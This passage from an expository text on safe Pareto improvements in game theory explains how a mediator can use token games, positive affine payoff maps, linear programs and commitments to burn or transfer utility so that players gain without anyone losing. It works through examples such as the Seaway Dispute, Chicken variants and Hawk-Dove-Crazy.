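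Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that players won't assign probabilities to default play. Such players can still accept the mediator's lottery, because its odds are part of the agreement and everyone knows them. Two rival countries can disagree about which of them would have backed down and still agree that a fair coin lands heads half the time. The guarantee therefore doesn't require players to forecast play, but it does require them to judge a lottery with known odds by its expected utility.

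Players who want a guarantee on realised payoffs need a stricter rule, under which the lottery may include only outcomes at least as good for everyone as the default outcome it replaces. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé, 2024) describes a related approach, called renegotiation, for players who act through computer programs. The programs replace an inefficient combination of actions with a Pareto improvement on it. If the replacement is a single combination of actions, no later draw can make anyone worse off.

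The Seaway Dispute has no SPI under the stricter rule. As in a pure token game, the mediator would have to leave (5, 0) and (0, 5) unchanged, and therefore all the other payoffs too.

The stricter rule still allows some lotteries. In the Complicated Temptation Game, the mediator could toss a fair coin between each default outcome and its replacement in the pure token game. Each player would expect to gain 0.5, and neither result of the toss could leave anyone worse off than the default outcome. For each default outcome, the payoffs available under this rule form a smaller convex set, the convex hull of the outcomes that are at least as good for everyone. A step towards a feasible target is therefore still feasible, and linear programming still applies.

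### Utility and money

Expected utility maximisers don't need the stricter rule, because their utilities already include their attitude to risk. If Country 1 would rather win the standoff for certain than face a ⅔ chance of (FN, FA) and a ⅓ chance of (FA, FN), then the table lists the wrong utilities for Country 1.

This is easy to get wrong if the payoffs are sums of money. Suppose the Seaway table listed billions of dollars, and both countries disliked financial risk. By default, a country that wins the standoff gets 5 billion for certain. In the token game, it gets 8 billion with probability ⅔ and loses 1 billion with probability ⅓. The average is still 5 billion, but a country that dislikes risk would prefer the certain amount. The token game would make the winner worse off, so it would not be an SPI.

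A pure token game avoids the risky draw, but its payoff map must still be positive affine in utility, not just in money.

Whether the feasible set is convex depends on how players value lotteries. A government that has to plan ports and patrols might dislike uncertainty, whatever the final result. It would then value an even lottery between two outcomes at less than the average of their values, and the mediator could not deliver some of the payoffs it expected to. If the loss comes from waiting, the mediator can reduce it by drawing the lottery as soon as the countries have revealed their tokens.

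## When a suitable payoff map exists and how to compute it

To set up a token game, the mediator needs a payoff map that meets three requirements:

1. It is positive affine for each player, with one slope *m* above zero and one constant *b* that apply at every outcome.
2. It lowers no player's payoff at any surviving outcome, and it raises some player's payoff at one or more of them.
3. It is feasible, so the mediator can deliver every new payoff profile, by lottery if necessary.

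Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that such a map exists exactly when some token game is both isomorphic to the reduced game and an SPI. So the mediator only has to find two numbers per player (four in the Seaway Dispute) instead of searching through all possible token games.

Because the mediator has so few numbers to choose, one outcome that it can't improve may stop it from improving any of the others.

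### One payoff profile for every outcome

A simple SPI doesn't need a payoff map, so it is worth checking whether one is possible before looking for a map. A token game can provide a simple SPI exactly when some feasible payoff profile is at least as good for everyone as every surviving outcome, and better for someone than at least one of them. If such a profile exists, the mediator can promise it whatever happens, by using a token game with one outcome. Conversely, if a token game is a simple SPI, the payoffs at any outcome the players might reach in it form such a profile.

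One can test this by hand by writing down each player's best surviving payoff and checking whether the mediator can give all the players at least that much at once. The Seaway Dispute fails this test, as shown earlier. In the Complicated Temptation Game, where two robots choose between two projects, the best surviving payoffs are 4 and 4. An even lottery between (R1, F1), with payoffs (5, 3), and (R2, F2), with payoffs (3, 5), gives each player 4 in expectation. The players can therefore agree on this lottery even if each player expects both robots to work on that player's favourite project by default. They need to assume only that dominated actions don't matter, not that they would play isomorphic games alike.

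A player may still prefer another SPI. The pure token game described earlier adds 1 to every payoff in this game, so a player who is sure of getting 4 by default would get 5.

In larger games, a linear program can search for a single lottery that gives every player an expected payoff at least as high as their best payoff among the surviving outcomes. It maximises the players' total gain, summed over those outcomes, and a simple SPI exists if the maximum is positive. If the mediator cannot use lotteries, one pass through the table is enough.

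If all the surviving outcomes have the same payoffs, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an SPI exists exactly when that payoff profile is not Pareto optimal. The rest of this section concerns games with at least two different surviving payoff profiles.

### Payoffs that cannot move

If the mediator can't raise a player's payoff at a surviving outcome without lowering someone else's, that payoff has to stay as it is, and we call it a fixed value for the player. At a Pareto optimal outcome, every player's payoff is a fixed value.

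A fixed value also restricts the player's other payoffs. If the old payoff is *v*, the player's gain from the map is

*mv* + *b* − *v* = (*m* − 1)*v* + *b*.

As a function of *v*, this is a straight line. It must be zero at every fixed value, and it can't be negative at any surviving payoff. That leaves few possibilities:

- If a player has two different fixed values, the line is zero at both and therefore everywhere, so none of the player's payoffs can change.
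- If a fixed value lies strictly between the player's lowest and highest surviving payoffs, a sloping line would be negative on one side of it. The line must therefore be flat, and again none of the player's payoffs can change.
- If the only fixed value is the player's highest surviving payoff, *m* can be below 1, which moves the lower payoffs up towards the highest.
- If the only fixed value is the player's lowest surviving payoff, *m* can be above 1, which moves the higher payoffs further up.

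In Symmetric Chicken, every outcome except the crash is Pareto optimal, so each driver's payoffs of 5, 1 and 3 are fixed. Two fixed values are enough to rule out any change, so the crash must stay at (−9, −9), even though the mediator could easily arrange something better. Symmetric Chicken also has no simple SPI, so no token game is an SPI on it, although a default remapping can be.

Symmetric Chicken has no dominated actions, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that token games can achieve only simple SPIs in such games. For two players, this is because the corners of the feasible set's Pareto optimal edge are outcomes in the table, and all of them survive if dominance eliminates nothing. Two or more corners give each player two fixed values, which rules out an SPI. If there is only one corner, it is the best outcome for both players, and the mediator can promise it.

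### Two-player games with Pareto optimal surviving outcomes

Sauerberg and Oesterheld worked out exactly when a suitable map exists for two players. This depends on how many surviving payoff profiles are Pareto optimal and, if only one is, on how it compares with the others. The game below can illustrate all the cases.

| | Left | Right | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9, 3 | 3, 1 | 12, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 4 | 4, 5 | 12, 0 |
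| **Idle** | 0, 12 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

For Player 2, Left strictly dominates Idle. Once we remove the Idle column, Up strictly dominates Idle for Player 1, which leaves the four cells in the top left. The mediator can still use the idle actions, and with lotteries over the whole table it can deliver any profile of nonnegative payoffs that sum to at most 12.

We can now change the four surviving payoff profiles and keep the rest of the table:

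| Up-Left | Up-Right | Down-Left | Down-Right | Pareto optimal | Does a suitable map exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 3 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 9 | (9, 3) and (3, 9) | No |
| 6, 6 | 2, 8 | 8, 2 | 1, 1 | (6, 6), in between for both | No |
| 7, 5 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 | (7, 5), best for both | Yes |
| 9, 3 | 2, 4 | 1, 7 | 5, 5 | (9, 3), best for Player 1 and worst for Player 2 | Yes |
| 9, 3 | 3, 1 | 1, 4 | 4, 5 | (9, 3), best for Player 1 and in between for Player 2 | Yes, but not with every feasible set |
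| 8, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 8 | None | Yes |

A suitable map never exists when there are two or more Pareto optimal profiles. Each player's payoff must differ between any two such profiles, because if one player got the same payoff from both, the profile that gives the other player more would be a Pareto improvement. Each player therefore has two fixed values.

The game with (6, 6) is a version of Chicken in which only the compromise is efficient. The mediator could improve on the other three outcomes if it could treat them separately. But 6 is a fixed value for both players, and each can also get 8, 2 or 1. A map that kept the 6 and raised the 2 and the 1 would have to lower the 8.

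If the only Pareto optimal profile is best for both players, the mediator can move the payoffs of every other profile towards that profile's payoffs. These are feasible, so every point between them and another profile's payoffs is feasible too. Moving halfway to (7, 5) turns (3, 1) into (5, 3), (1, 2) into (4, 3.5) and (4, 4) into (5.5, 4.5). Moving all the way would give a simple SPI.

Suppose instead that the one Pareto optimal profile is best for Player 1 and worst for Player 2, like (9, 3) in the fourth row. The mediator can then keep Player 2's payoffs unchanged and move Player 1's towards 9. For example, the outcome (1, 7) isn't Pareto optimal, so the mediator can deliver some improvement on it, such as (1, 11). The line from (1, 11) to (9, 3) passes through (5, 7), which gives Player 1 an extra 4 and Player 2 the same as before. This works for every outcome at which Player 1 gets less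 than 9. Any improvement gives Player 2 at least as much as the original outcome, and (9, 3) gives Player 2 no more than the original outcome, so some point on the line between them gives Player 2 exactly the original payoff.

In this example, the mediator can move Player 1's payoffs halfway to 9, which gives the map 0.5*v* + 4.5. The four profiles become (9, 3), (5.5, 4), (5, 7) and (7, 5). Player 2 gains nothing from this map but can gain from others. Player 2's only fixed value is the lowest payoff, 3, so the mediator can raise the higher ones. If it uses 0.75*v* + 2.25 for Player 1 and 1.5*v* − 1.5 for Player 2, the profiles become (9, 3), (3.75, 4.5), (3, 9) and (6, 6), and both players gain at every outcome except the first.

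A profile that is worst for both players cannot be the only Pareto optimal one, because every other surviving profile would improve on it.

In the remaining case with one Pareto optimal profile, that profile is best for one player and in between for the other. In the original table, (9, 3) is best for Player 1, but Player 2 can also get 1, 4 or 5. Player 2's payoffs therefore can't change, and Player 1's can only move towards 9. A suitable map exists exactly if the mediator can raise Player 1's payoff a little at every outcome where it is below 9, without changing Player 2's payoff.

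In this example, Player 1's payoffs can be raised without changing Player 2's. Player 1 could get up to 9 instead of 3 while Player 2 still gets 1, up to 8 instead of 1 while Player 2 gets 4, and up to 7 instead of 4 while Player 2 gets 5. The last limit is the tightest, since 7 is 60% of the way from 4 to 9. The map 0.4*v* + 5.4 moves each of Player 1's payoffs 60% of the way to 9, the most this limit allows, and turns the four profiles into (9, 3), (6.6, 1), (5.8, 4) and (7, 5).

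If we delete Player 2's idle column, Player 1 gets at most three times as much as Player 2 in every remaining cell, and therefore in every lottery over those cells. At (3, 1), Player 1 can't get more than 3 unless Player 2 gets more than 1. This makes 3 a second fixed value for Player 1, so no suitable map exists, even though (3, 1) isn't Pareto optimal. The mediator could replace (3, 1) with (9, 3), but that would raise Player 2's payoff, which has to stay the same. A map would exist again if Player 2 could destroy the surplus.

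### Games with no Pareto optimal surviving outcome

With two players, a suitable map always exists if no surviving profile is Pareto optimal. In the last row of the table above, for example, the mediator can add 1 to every payoff. In general, it can move every profile's payoffs a short way towards a target that gives each player their highest payoff in the feasible set, though the target itself is usually outside that set.

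In the Seaway Dispute, this target is (10, 10). Take the outcome (5, 0), where only Country 1 sends its navy. Country 1 is 5 short of the target and Country 2 is 10 short, and we need a feasible profile that closes the same share of both gaps:

- At (5, 2), Country 1 has closed none of its gap and Country 2 has closed 20%.
- At (10, −10), Country 1 has closed its whole gap, while Country 2's gap has doubled.

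Country 1 has closed a smaller share of its gap than Country 2 at the first profile and a larger share at the second, so the shares must be equal somewhere on the line between them. This happens at about (5.45, 0.91), where each country has closed 1/11 of its gap. The mediator can deliver this profile because the first two are feasible and the feasible set is convex.

The same method works for other outcomes. Any outcome that isn't Pareto optimal has a feasible improvement. If the improvement closes more of one player's gap than the other's, the mediator combines it with a profile that gives the other player their highest feasible payoff. If one player already gets their highest feasible payoff at the original outcome, any improvement helps only the other player, so it already moves directly toward the target. The mediator then applies the smallest of the feasible steps to all outcomes.

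This proves that a map exists, but that map may be far from the best. If the mediator moves (5, 0) a fraction *s* of the way to (10, 10), the payoffs total 5 + 15*s*. This total can't exceed 7, so *s* is at most 2/15, or about 13%.

With the best surviving payoffs, (5, 5), as the target, the step can be the longer 40% described earlier. Again, (5, 0) sets the limit, because its total of 5 + 5*s* reaches 7 at *s* = 0.4. The resulting map is 0.6*v* + 2.

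This map can be written as *v* + 0.4(5 − *v*), so whatever a country believes about default play, its expected gain is 0.4 times the difference between 5 and its expected default payoff. If it considers all four outcomes equally likely, its expected default payoff is (2 + 5 + 0 − 10)/4 = −0.75, so it gains 0.4 × 5.75 = 2.3. The step towards (10, 10) would give it only about 1.43. A country certain to win the standoff gains nothing from 0.6*v* + 2 but would gain about 0.67 from the step towards (10, 10).

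The proof uses the highest feasible payoffs as its target because the best surviving payoffs don't work in every game. If an outcome already gives Player 1 the best surviving payoff, the step has to raise only Player 2's payoff, which the mediator may be unable to do.

### Why the argument fails for three players

The argument relies on the fact that, on a flat surface, a line connecting the two sides of another line must cross it. But with three players, payoff profiles are points in three-dimensional space, where one line can pass another without touching it.

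The following example shows that the result itself also fails. Suppose no two of the three players can ever get more than 2 between them. The surviving outcomes have the payoffs (−1, −1, −1) and the three profiles in this table:

| Surviving payoffs | Feasible improvement | Fixed values |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2 for Player 1, 0 for Player 2 |
| −1, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 0 | 2 for Player 2, 0 for Player 3 |
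| 0, −1, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 2 for Player 3, 0 for Player 1 |

None of the surviving profiles is Pareto optimal, so the mediator can improve each outcome separately. But in the first row, Players 1 and 2 already share the full 2, so neither can gain unless the other loses. The same is true of Players 2 and 3 in the second row, and of Players 3 and 1 in the third. The values 0 and 2 are therefore fixed for every player, and the only possible positive affine map leaves all payoffs unchanged.

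So with three or more players, it isn't enough to check whether the surviving outcomes are Pareto optimal.

### A linear program for any number of players

A computer can test the three requirements directly. Sauerberg and Oesterheld do this with a linear program that looks for the map and the mediator's lotteries at the same time. Number the players *i* = 1, 2, … and the different surviving payoff profiles *j* = 1, 2, …, and write *v<sub>ij</sub>* for player *i*'s payoff in profile *j*. The program chooses:

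- two numbers *m<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* for each player
- for each profile *j*, a probability *p<sub>j</sub>*(*a*) for every outcome *a* in the original table, including the outcomes that dominance eliminates

It maximises the total gain,

Σ<sub>*j*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*m<sub>i</sub>v<sub>ij</sub>* + *b<sub>i</sub>* − *v<sub>ij</sub>*),

under these constraints:

- *p<sub>j</sub>*(*a*) ≥ 0 and Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>*(*a*) = 1, so each set of probabilities is a lottery
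- *m<sub>i</sub>* ≥ 0, so no player's preferences are reversed
- *m<sub>i</sub>v<sub>ij</sub>* + *b<sub>i</sub>* ≥ *v<sub>ij</sub>*, so no payoff falls
- Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>*(*a*) u<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*) = *m<sub>i</sub>v<sub>ij</sub>* + *b<sub>i</sub>*, so each lottery delivers exactly the promised payoffs

The old payoffs are known numbers, so the objective and all the constraints are linear. In the Seaway Dispute, the program has 4 variables for the map and 4 × 16 = 64 for the lotteries. In general, the number of variables grows at most with the square of the number of cells in the table, so the program can be solved in polynomial time.

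The map that changes nothing always satisfies the constraints and has a total gain of 0, so the maximum is never negative. A suitable map exists exactly when the maximum is positive. If a suitable map exists, it satisfies the constraints, and its total gain is positive because someone gains and no one loses. Conversely, if the maximum is positive, the map that attains it meets all the requirements except that some *m<sub>i</sub>* may be zero, which the mediator can repair.

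For the Seaway Dispute, the maximum is 18.4. The map 0.6*v* + 2 achieves it, giving each country gains of 0, 1.2, 2 and 6. For Symmetric Chicken, the maximum is 0.

Solvers make small rounding errors, so a computed maximum may be slightly above zero when the true one is zero. In their experiments with random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld counted a maximum as positive only if it was above 10<sup>−9</sup>. In test runs, the computed maxima for games without an SPI were well below this threshold. The smallest improvements the solver found were far above it, and manual checks confirmed that they were genuine.

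### Choosing what to maximise

The program can maximise any weighted sum of the new payoffs. If the weights are the probabilities of the outcomes, it maximises the players' total expected payoff. In the Seaway Dispute with four equally likely outcomes, 0.6*v* + 2 is the best map by this measure, because equal weights don't change the ranking of the maps.

The weights can also come from each player's own beliefs, even if these conflict. Suppose each country is certain that it will win the standoff, and the program maximises the sum of what the two countries expect. The best map is then 1.08*v* + 0.8:

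| Default payoffs | With 0.6*v* + 2 | With 1.08*v* + 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 2.96, 2.96 |
| 5, 0 | 5, 2 | 6.2, 0.8 |
| 0, 5 | 2, 5 | 0.8, 6.2 |
| −10, −10 | −4, −4 | −10, −10 |

Both maps are SPIs. Each country expects 6.2 from the second map and 5 from the first, so both would choose the second. But if both act on their overconfident beliefs, both write Token PN and reach the one outcome that the second map doesn't improve.

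The program can also maximise the smallest expected gain of any player. To do this, we add a variable α, require that it not exceed any player's expected gain, and maximise it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld do this in their follow-up paper. With four equally likely outcomes in the Seaway Dispute, the result is again 0.6*v* + 2, which gives each country 2.3. Some other measures of fairness, such as the product of the players' gains, are not linear and need other methods.

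### Zero slopes and the missing optimum

The program's solution may have a slope of zero. The mediator can fix this by mixing in a small share ε of the map that leaves payoffs unchanged. Each slope *m* then becomes (1 − ε)*m* + ε, which is at least ε.

However, the repair reduces the total gain. In the Complicated Temptation Game, the program assigns (4, 4) to every surviving outcome, which makes both slopes zero. The totals rise from 6, 6 and 2 to 8 each, a gain of 10. After the repair, the gain is 10(1 − ε), which is below 10 for every positive ε but approaches 10 as ε shrinks.

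No other map with positive slopes reaches 10 either. It would have to make the total 8 at every surviving outcome, because 8 is the highest total in the game. But both players get more at (4, 2) than at (1, 1), and positive slopes preserve this order, so the total at (1, 1) must be lower than the total at (4, 2), which is at most 8. So there is no best map, although the mediator can get as close as it likes to a gain of 10, which is called the supremum.

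In this game, the players can agree on (4, 4), which is a simple SPI and achieves the full gain of 10. With more players, this may not be possible. Suppose a spectator of Symmetric Chicken bets on whether Player 1 will dare. The spectator gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and the bet doesn't affect the drivers. The drivers' payoffs still can't change, but the mediator can help the spectator. If the spectator guesses wrong, the mediator can switch the bet to the correct guess with probability *s* without changing the driving. The spectator gets 1 after a correct guess and an expected *s* after a wrong one, so the slope is 1 − *s*.

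Every *s* above 0 and below 1 gives an SPI, and a higher *s* is always better for the spectator. At *s* = 1, the spectator gets 1 whatever happens and no longer has a reason to prefer either guess. The token game is then no longer isomorphic to the original, so the assumption about isomorphic games doesn't apply to it. A simple SPI is out of the question too, because it would have to give both drivers 5. (The game is also an exception to the rule that token games can achieve only simple SPIs if dominance eliminates nothing. With three or more players, the rule doesn't always hold.)

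To find out whether a best map exists, Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve the program in two stages. They first maximise the chosen objective. Then they hold it at its maximum and maximise an extra variable μ, which may not exceed any player's slope or the total gain. If μ comes out positive, all the slopes are positive and someone gains, so the map is a best one. If μ is zero, no suitable map reaches the maximum, because any map that did would allow a positive μ. The mediator can still approach the maximum with the mixture

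(1 − 2ε) × (the program's solution) + ε × (any suitable map) + ε × (the unchanged map).

The unchanged map keeps the slopes above zero, and the suitable map ensures that someone gains. As ε shrinks, the objective approaches its maximum.

In practice, the mediator shouldn't make ε too small, because players may choose less carefully when the stakes are very low. The mediator can avoid this by setting a minimum slope, such as *m<sub>i</sub>* ≥ 0.1. This is another linear constraint, and it also ensures that the program's solution has positive slopes. In the Complicated Temptation Game, the best map under this constraint is 0.1*v* + 3.7 for both players, with a total gain of 9.6.

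## Enlarging the feasible set by destroying, transferring or selling utility

Many games have no suitable payoff map because the mediator can't deliver the payoffs that such a map would assign. So far, the mediator could only carry out outcomes from the game table or lotteries over them. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players commit to destroying some of their own utility, paying each other, or paying someone outside the game, depending on the result of the token game. Each of these commitments enlarges the feasible set. The map must still be positive affine for each player, and it must raise at least one player's payoff without lowering anyone's.

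### Destroying utility

A player can destroy utility by giving something up without benefiting anyone in the game. Economists call this money burning. If the mediator can deliver (5, 5), it can now also deliver (5, 0), by having Player 2 burn 5. The feasible set therefore gains every payoff profile that lies below one the mediator could already deliver:

{*v* : *r* ≥ *v* for some *r* in the convex hull of the game's payoffs}.

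Destroying utility can help because a payoff map sometimes has to withhold a gain from one player to help the other, and destroying the gain makes that possible.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example is the game Hawk-Dove-Crazy. Each player can choose Hawk, Dove or Crazy. Hawk beats Dove, Dove beats Crazy, and Crazy beats Hawk, roughly as in rock-paper-scissors. Player 1 can also choose Superdove, and Player 2 can also choose Refrain. Superdove gives the players (5, 5) against Refrain and (−2, 12) against anything else. Refrain is strictly dominated, and once it is removed, Superdove is too. The reduced game is symmetric and has three actions for each player.

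One suitable map leaves Player 2's payoffs unchanged and moves Player 1's halfway to 6, Player 1's highest surviving payoff. Player 1's new payoff is 0.5*v* + 3. Here is how the mediator delivers three of the promised profiles:

| Default payoffs | Promised payoffs | What the mediator carries out |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 | 6, 2 | (Hawk, Dove) |
| 2, 6 | 4, 6 | 6/7 (Superdove, Refrain) + 1/7 (Superdove, Hawk) |
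| 4, 0 | 5, 0 | (Superdove, Refrain), after which Player 2 burns 5 |

None of the other promised profiles gives either player more than 5, so the mediator can carry out (Superdove, Refrain) and have the players destroy any utility beyond the promised amount.

Without burning, this game has no token SPI. The profile (6, 2) is Pareto optimal, so its payoffs are fixed values. Player 2 also gets 0 and 6 at other surviving outcomes, so 2 is an in-between value and none of Player 2's payoffs can change. But at (4, 0), the mediator can't give Player 1 more than 4 without giving Player 2 more than 0. If Player 2 kept that gain, they would have more reason to choose the action that leads there.

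The players can burn less than 5. An even lottery between the outcomes worth (4, 0) and (6, 2) is worth (5, 1), so Player 2 would need to burn only 1. Either way, the players must burn the whole difference between the lottery's value and what the mediator promised.

### When burning helps

For two players, Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that a suitable map with burning exists in exactly two cases:

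- No surviving payoff profile is Pareto optimal.
- Exactly one is, it gives one of the players their highest surviving payoff, and that player has at least one other surviving payoff.

In the first case, a suitable map exists even without burning, as shown earlier. In the second case, suppose the Pareto optimal profile is best for Player 1. The mediator moves Player 1's payoffs a small step towards that best payoff and leaves Player 2's unchanged. This is possible because wherever Player 1 gets less than the best payoff, the mediator can help Player 1 without harming Player 2. If this also benefits Player 2, Player 2 burns the gain. In all other games, fixed values rule out any change.

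Burning adds something to ordinary token games only if the single Pareto optimal profile is best for one player and neither best nor worst for the other. In an ordinary token game of this kind, the mediator has to be able to raise the first player's payoffs while leaving the second player's unchanged. Burning removes this condition, but the second player's payoffs still can't change. This implies Sauerberg and Oesterheld's corollary that if a two-player game has no ordinary token SPI, an SPI with burning can benefit only one player.

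Burning utility doesn't affect simple SPIs, because a payoff profile that is good enough for everyone after burning is at least as good before it. The linear program for finding a map changes only in that each lottery must be worth at least the promised payoffs, rather than exactly that much.

### Making the destruction credible

Players have a reason to cancel the burning once they know the token outcome. In Hawk-Dove-Crazy, they might be able to get (5, 5) but have a contract that requires Player 2 to destroy 5. Player 1 loses nothing if they cancel the contract. But if Player 2 foresees this, the token outcome is worth more than 0 to Player 2 from the start, and the payoffs no longer follow the map.

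Contract theorists know this problem well. In *Contracting with Third Parties* (2009), Baliga and Sjöström discuss contracts that punish a buyer and a seller by destroying value, which the two may later renegotiate. They suggest fines paid to a third party instead, since a fine only transfers money and leaves no waste to renegotiate. Player 2 could likewise pay the 5 to an outsider. The recipient must be someone neither player cares about, because Player 2 would keep part of the gain by donating to a cause that Player 2 values.

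*Money Burning Improves Mediated Communication* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about commitment in a setting where an informed sender communicates through a mediator. If the sender can't commit, burning money is only a voluntary signal. It becomes useful if the sender can commit the mediator to impose it.

An SPI burns utility in a token game to keep incentives as they were, whereas an older use of burning changes how people play. Souza and Rêgo (2012), in *Mixed Equilibrium*, study when a player's expected payoff in a mixed equilibrium rises as one of that player's own payoffs falls. In symmetric Chicken, for example, suppose Player 1 commits to burning 8 after a crash, which lowers Player 1's crash payoff from −9 to −17. In the new mixed equilibrium, Player 2 dares with probability 1/10 instead of 1/6, and Player 1's expected payoff rises from 2.67 to 2.8. But this gain relies on the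 players reaching that equilibrium, and Player 1 is worse off if the players crash.

### Transferring utility between the players

Suppose instead that the players can commit to paying each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that each unit of utility transferred lowers the payer's payoff by exactly 1 and raises the recipient's by exactly 1, and that no player runs out of utility to transfer. Geffner (2026) points out in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* that such transfers leave the sum of the players' payoffs unchanged, while burning utility lowers it.

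The mediator can therefore deliver any profile whose total lies between the lowest and the highest totals in the table. It runs a lottery with the right total, and the players then pay each other until each has the promised payoff. A map that lowers nobody's payoff can't bring the total below the lowest one in the table, so only the upper limit matters:

new payoffs of all players added together ≤ highest total in the original table.

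Once players can make transfers, letting them burn utility as well doesn't help, because the only payoff profiles it would add have totals too low for an SPI.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with Chicken with Concede, in which Player 2 has an extra action:

| Chicken with Concede | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

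Swerve strictly dominates Concede for Player 2, so the reduced game is Symmetric Chicken. But a binding agreement can still use Concede, which raises the highest total from 6 to 8. The map 0.5*v* + 2.5 for both players then works as follows:

| What the drivers announce | Default payoffs | Promised payoffs | What the mediator carries out | Payment from Player 1 to Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
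| Both announce Token Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | 5/12 (Dare, Dare) + 7/12 (Swerve, Swerve) | 0 |
| Only Player 1 announces Token Dare | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | (Dare, Concede) | 3 |
| Only Player 2 announces Token Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | (Dare, Concede) | 5 |
| Both announce Token Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | (Dare, Concede) | 4 |

In the first row, the lottery gives each driver 5/12 × (−9) + 7/12 × 3 = −2. Both drivers gain in every case except where a driver would have won 5 by default. Each driver still prefers Token Dare if the other's chance of daring is below 1/6. In the last three rows, Player 1 starts with 8 and gives part of it away.

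Without payments or burning, this game has no SPI. The profile (1, 5) is Pareto optimal, and 1 lies between Player 1's other payoffs, so Player 1's payoffs can't change, and neither can Player 2's payoff of 5. Player 1 gets −9 only if a crash is certain, so the mediator can't raise Player 2's payoff from a crash without also raising Player 1's. Player 2's −9 therefore can't change either, which fixes all of Player 2's payoffs.

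With burning alone, the mediator can move Player 2's payoffs 2/7 of the way towards 5. The crash profile becomes (−9, −5). The mediator can deliver these payoffs with a lottery worth (−5, −5), after which Player 1 burns 4. Only Player 2 benefits, as the corollary requires. With payments, both players can benefit.

Payments can also replace some lotteries. In the Seaway Dispute, the mediator promised (5, 2) if only Country 1 wrote Token PN, and used a lottery that always left one of the countries at −1. If the countries can pay each other, the mediator can instead carry out (FN, FA), worth (8, −1), and have Country 1 pay 3 to Country 2, so that they get exactly the promised (5, 2).

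### When payments make an improvement possible

A surviving profile that already has the highest total in the table can't change, because any gain for one player would be a loss for another. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that a suitable map with payments exists in exactly two cases:

- No surviving profile has the highest total in the table.
- Some player gets the same payoff in all the surviving profiles that do, this payoff is the player's highest or lowest surviving payoff, and the player has at least one other surviving payoff.

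In the first case, the mediator finds the surviving profile whose total is closest to the highest total and divides the gap equally among the players. In the Seaway Dispute, the highest total is 7 and the closest surviving total is 5, so the mediator can add 1 to every payoff. In the second case, the mediator changes only the one player's payoffs, moving them towards that player's highest payoff or away from the lowest.

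The result holds for any number of players. One of the three-player games described earlier had no suitable map, although the mediator could improve each outcome separately. The payoffs in each of its surviving outcomes total at most 1, while (2, 0, 0), whose payoffs total 2, is feasible. With payments, the mediator can add 1/3 to every player's payoff in each of these outcomes. The linear program also becomes much smaller, because it checks only totals instead of searching for lotteries.

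Payments can help even if dominance eliminates no actions. Asymmetric Chicken, for example, has the same payoffs as Symmetric Chicken, except that Player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for daring while Player 2 swerves. That outcome, (6, 1), is now the only one with the highest total, 7. Player 1's other payoffs can move towards 6 because it is their highest, but Player 2's payoffs can't change because 1 is between their highest and lowest.

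The tightest limit comes from (1, 5). Its total is 6, so Player 1 can gain at most 1, which is 20% of the distance from 1 to 6. The map for Player 1 is therefore 0.8*v* + 1.2:

| Default payoffs | Promised payoffs | Lottery | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9, −9 | −6, −9 | 7/8 (Dare, Dare) + 1/8 (Swerve, Swerve) | Player 2 pays 1.5 |
| 6, 1 | 6, 1 | (Dare, Swerve) for certain | None |
| 1, 5 | 2, 5 | (Dare, Swerve) for certain | Player 1 pays 4 |
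| 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 | 0.6 (Dare, Swerve) + 0.4 (Swerve, Swerve) | Player 1 pays 1.2 |

In the first row, the lottery is worth (−7.5, −7.5), and the payment turns this into (−6, −9). In the last row, the lottery is worth (4.8, 1.8), which becomes (3.6, 3). No map with payments gives either player more at any outcome.

Symmetric Chicken, by contrast, has three surviving profiles with the highest total: (5, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3). Each driver's payoff is different in all three, so nothing can change. With payments, a simple SPI requires only that the players' best surviving payoffs add up to no more than the highest total, but Symmetric Chicken doesn't meet this condition either.

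### Costly and limited payments

The assumption that transfers are lossless matters a great deal in Asymmetric Chicken. Suppose 10% of every payment goes to fees. To raise Player 2 from 1 to 5, Player 1 has to pay 4.44, which leaves Player 1 with 1.56 instead of the 2 that would remain without fees. Player 1's payoffs can then move only 11% of the way to 6. If fees take 20% or more, Player 1 has to pay at least 5, which is everything Player 1 gains from getting (6, 1) instead of (1, 5), so no SPI is left.

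Spending limits do less damage. If Player 1 can transfer at most 1, the mediator can replace (1, 5) with a lottery that gives (6, 1) with probability 1/4 and (1, 5) with probability 3/4. The lottery's expected payoffs are (2.25, 4), which become (1.25, 5) after Player 1 transfers 1 to Player 2. Player 1 gains 0.25, compared with 1 without the limit. This gain is 5% of the distance from 1 to 6, and the other payoffs can move by the same percentage of their distance to 6.

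The assumption that transfers are linear is harder to justify, because a payment between a rich country and a poor one may change their utilities by very different amounts. The players' total payoff then depends on who holds the money, so a limit on that total no longer describes what the mediator can deliver.

### Why the players must agree on payments together

Payments can do harm if each player promises them independently. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) showed that binding offers of payments before a game don't always lead to efficient outcomes, even if everyone has complete information and contracts cost nothing.

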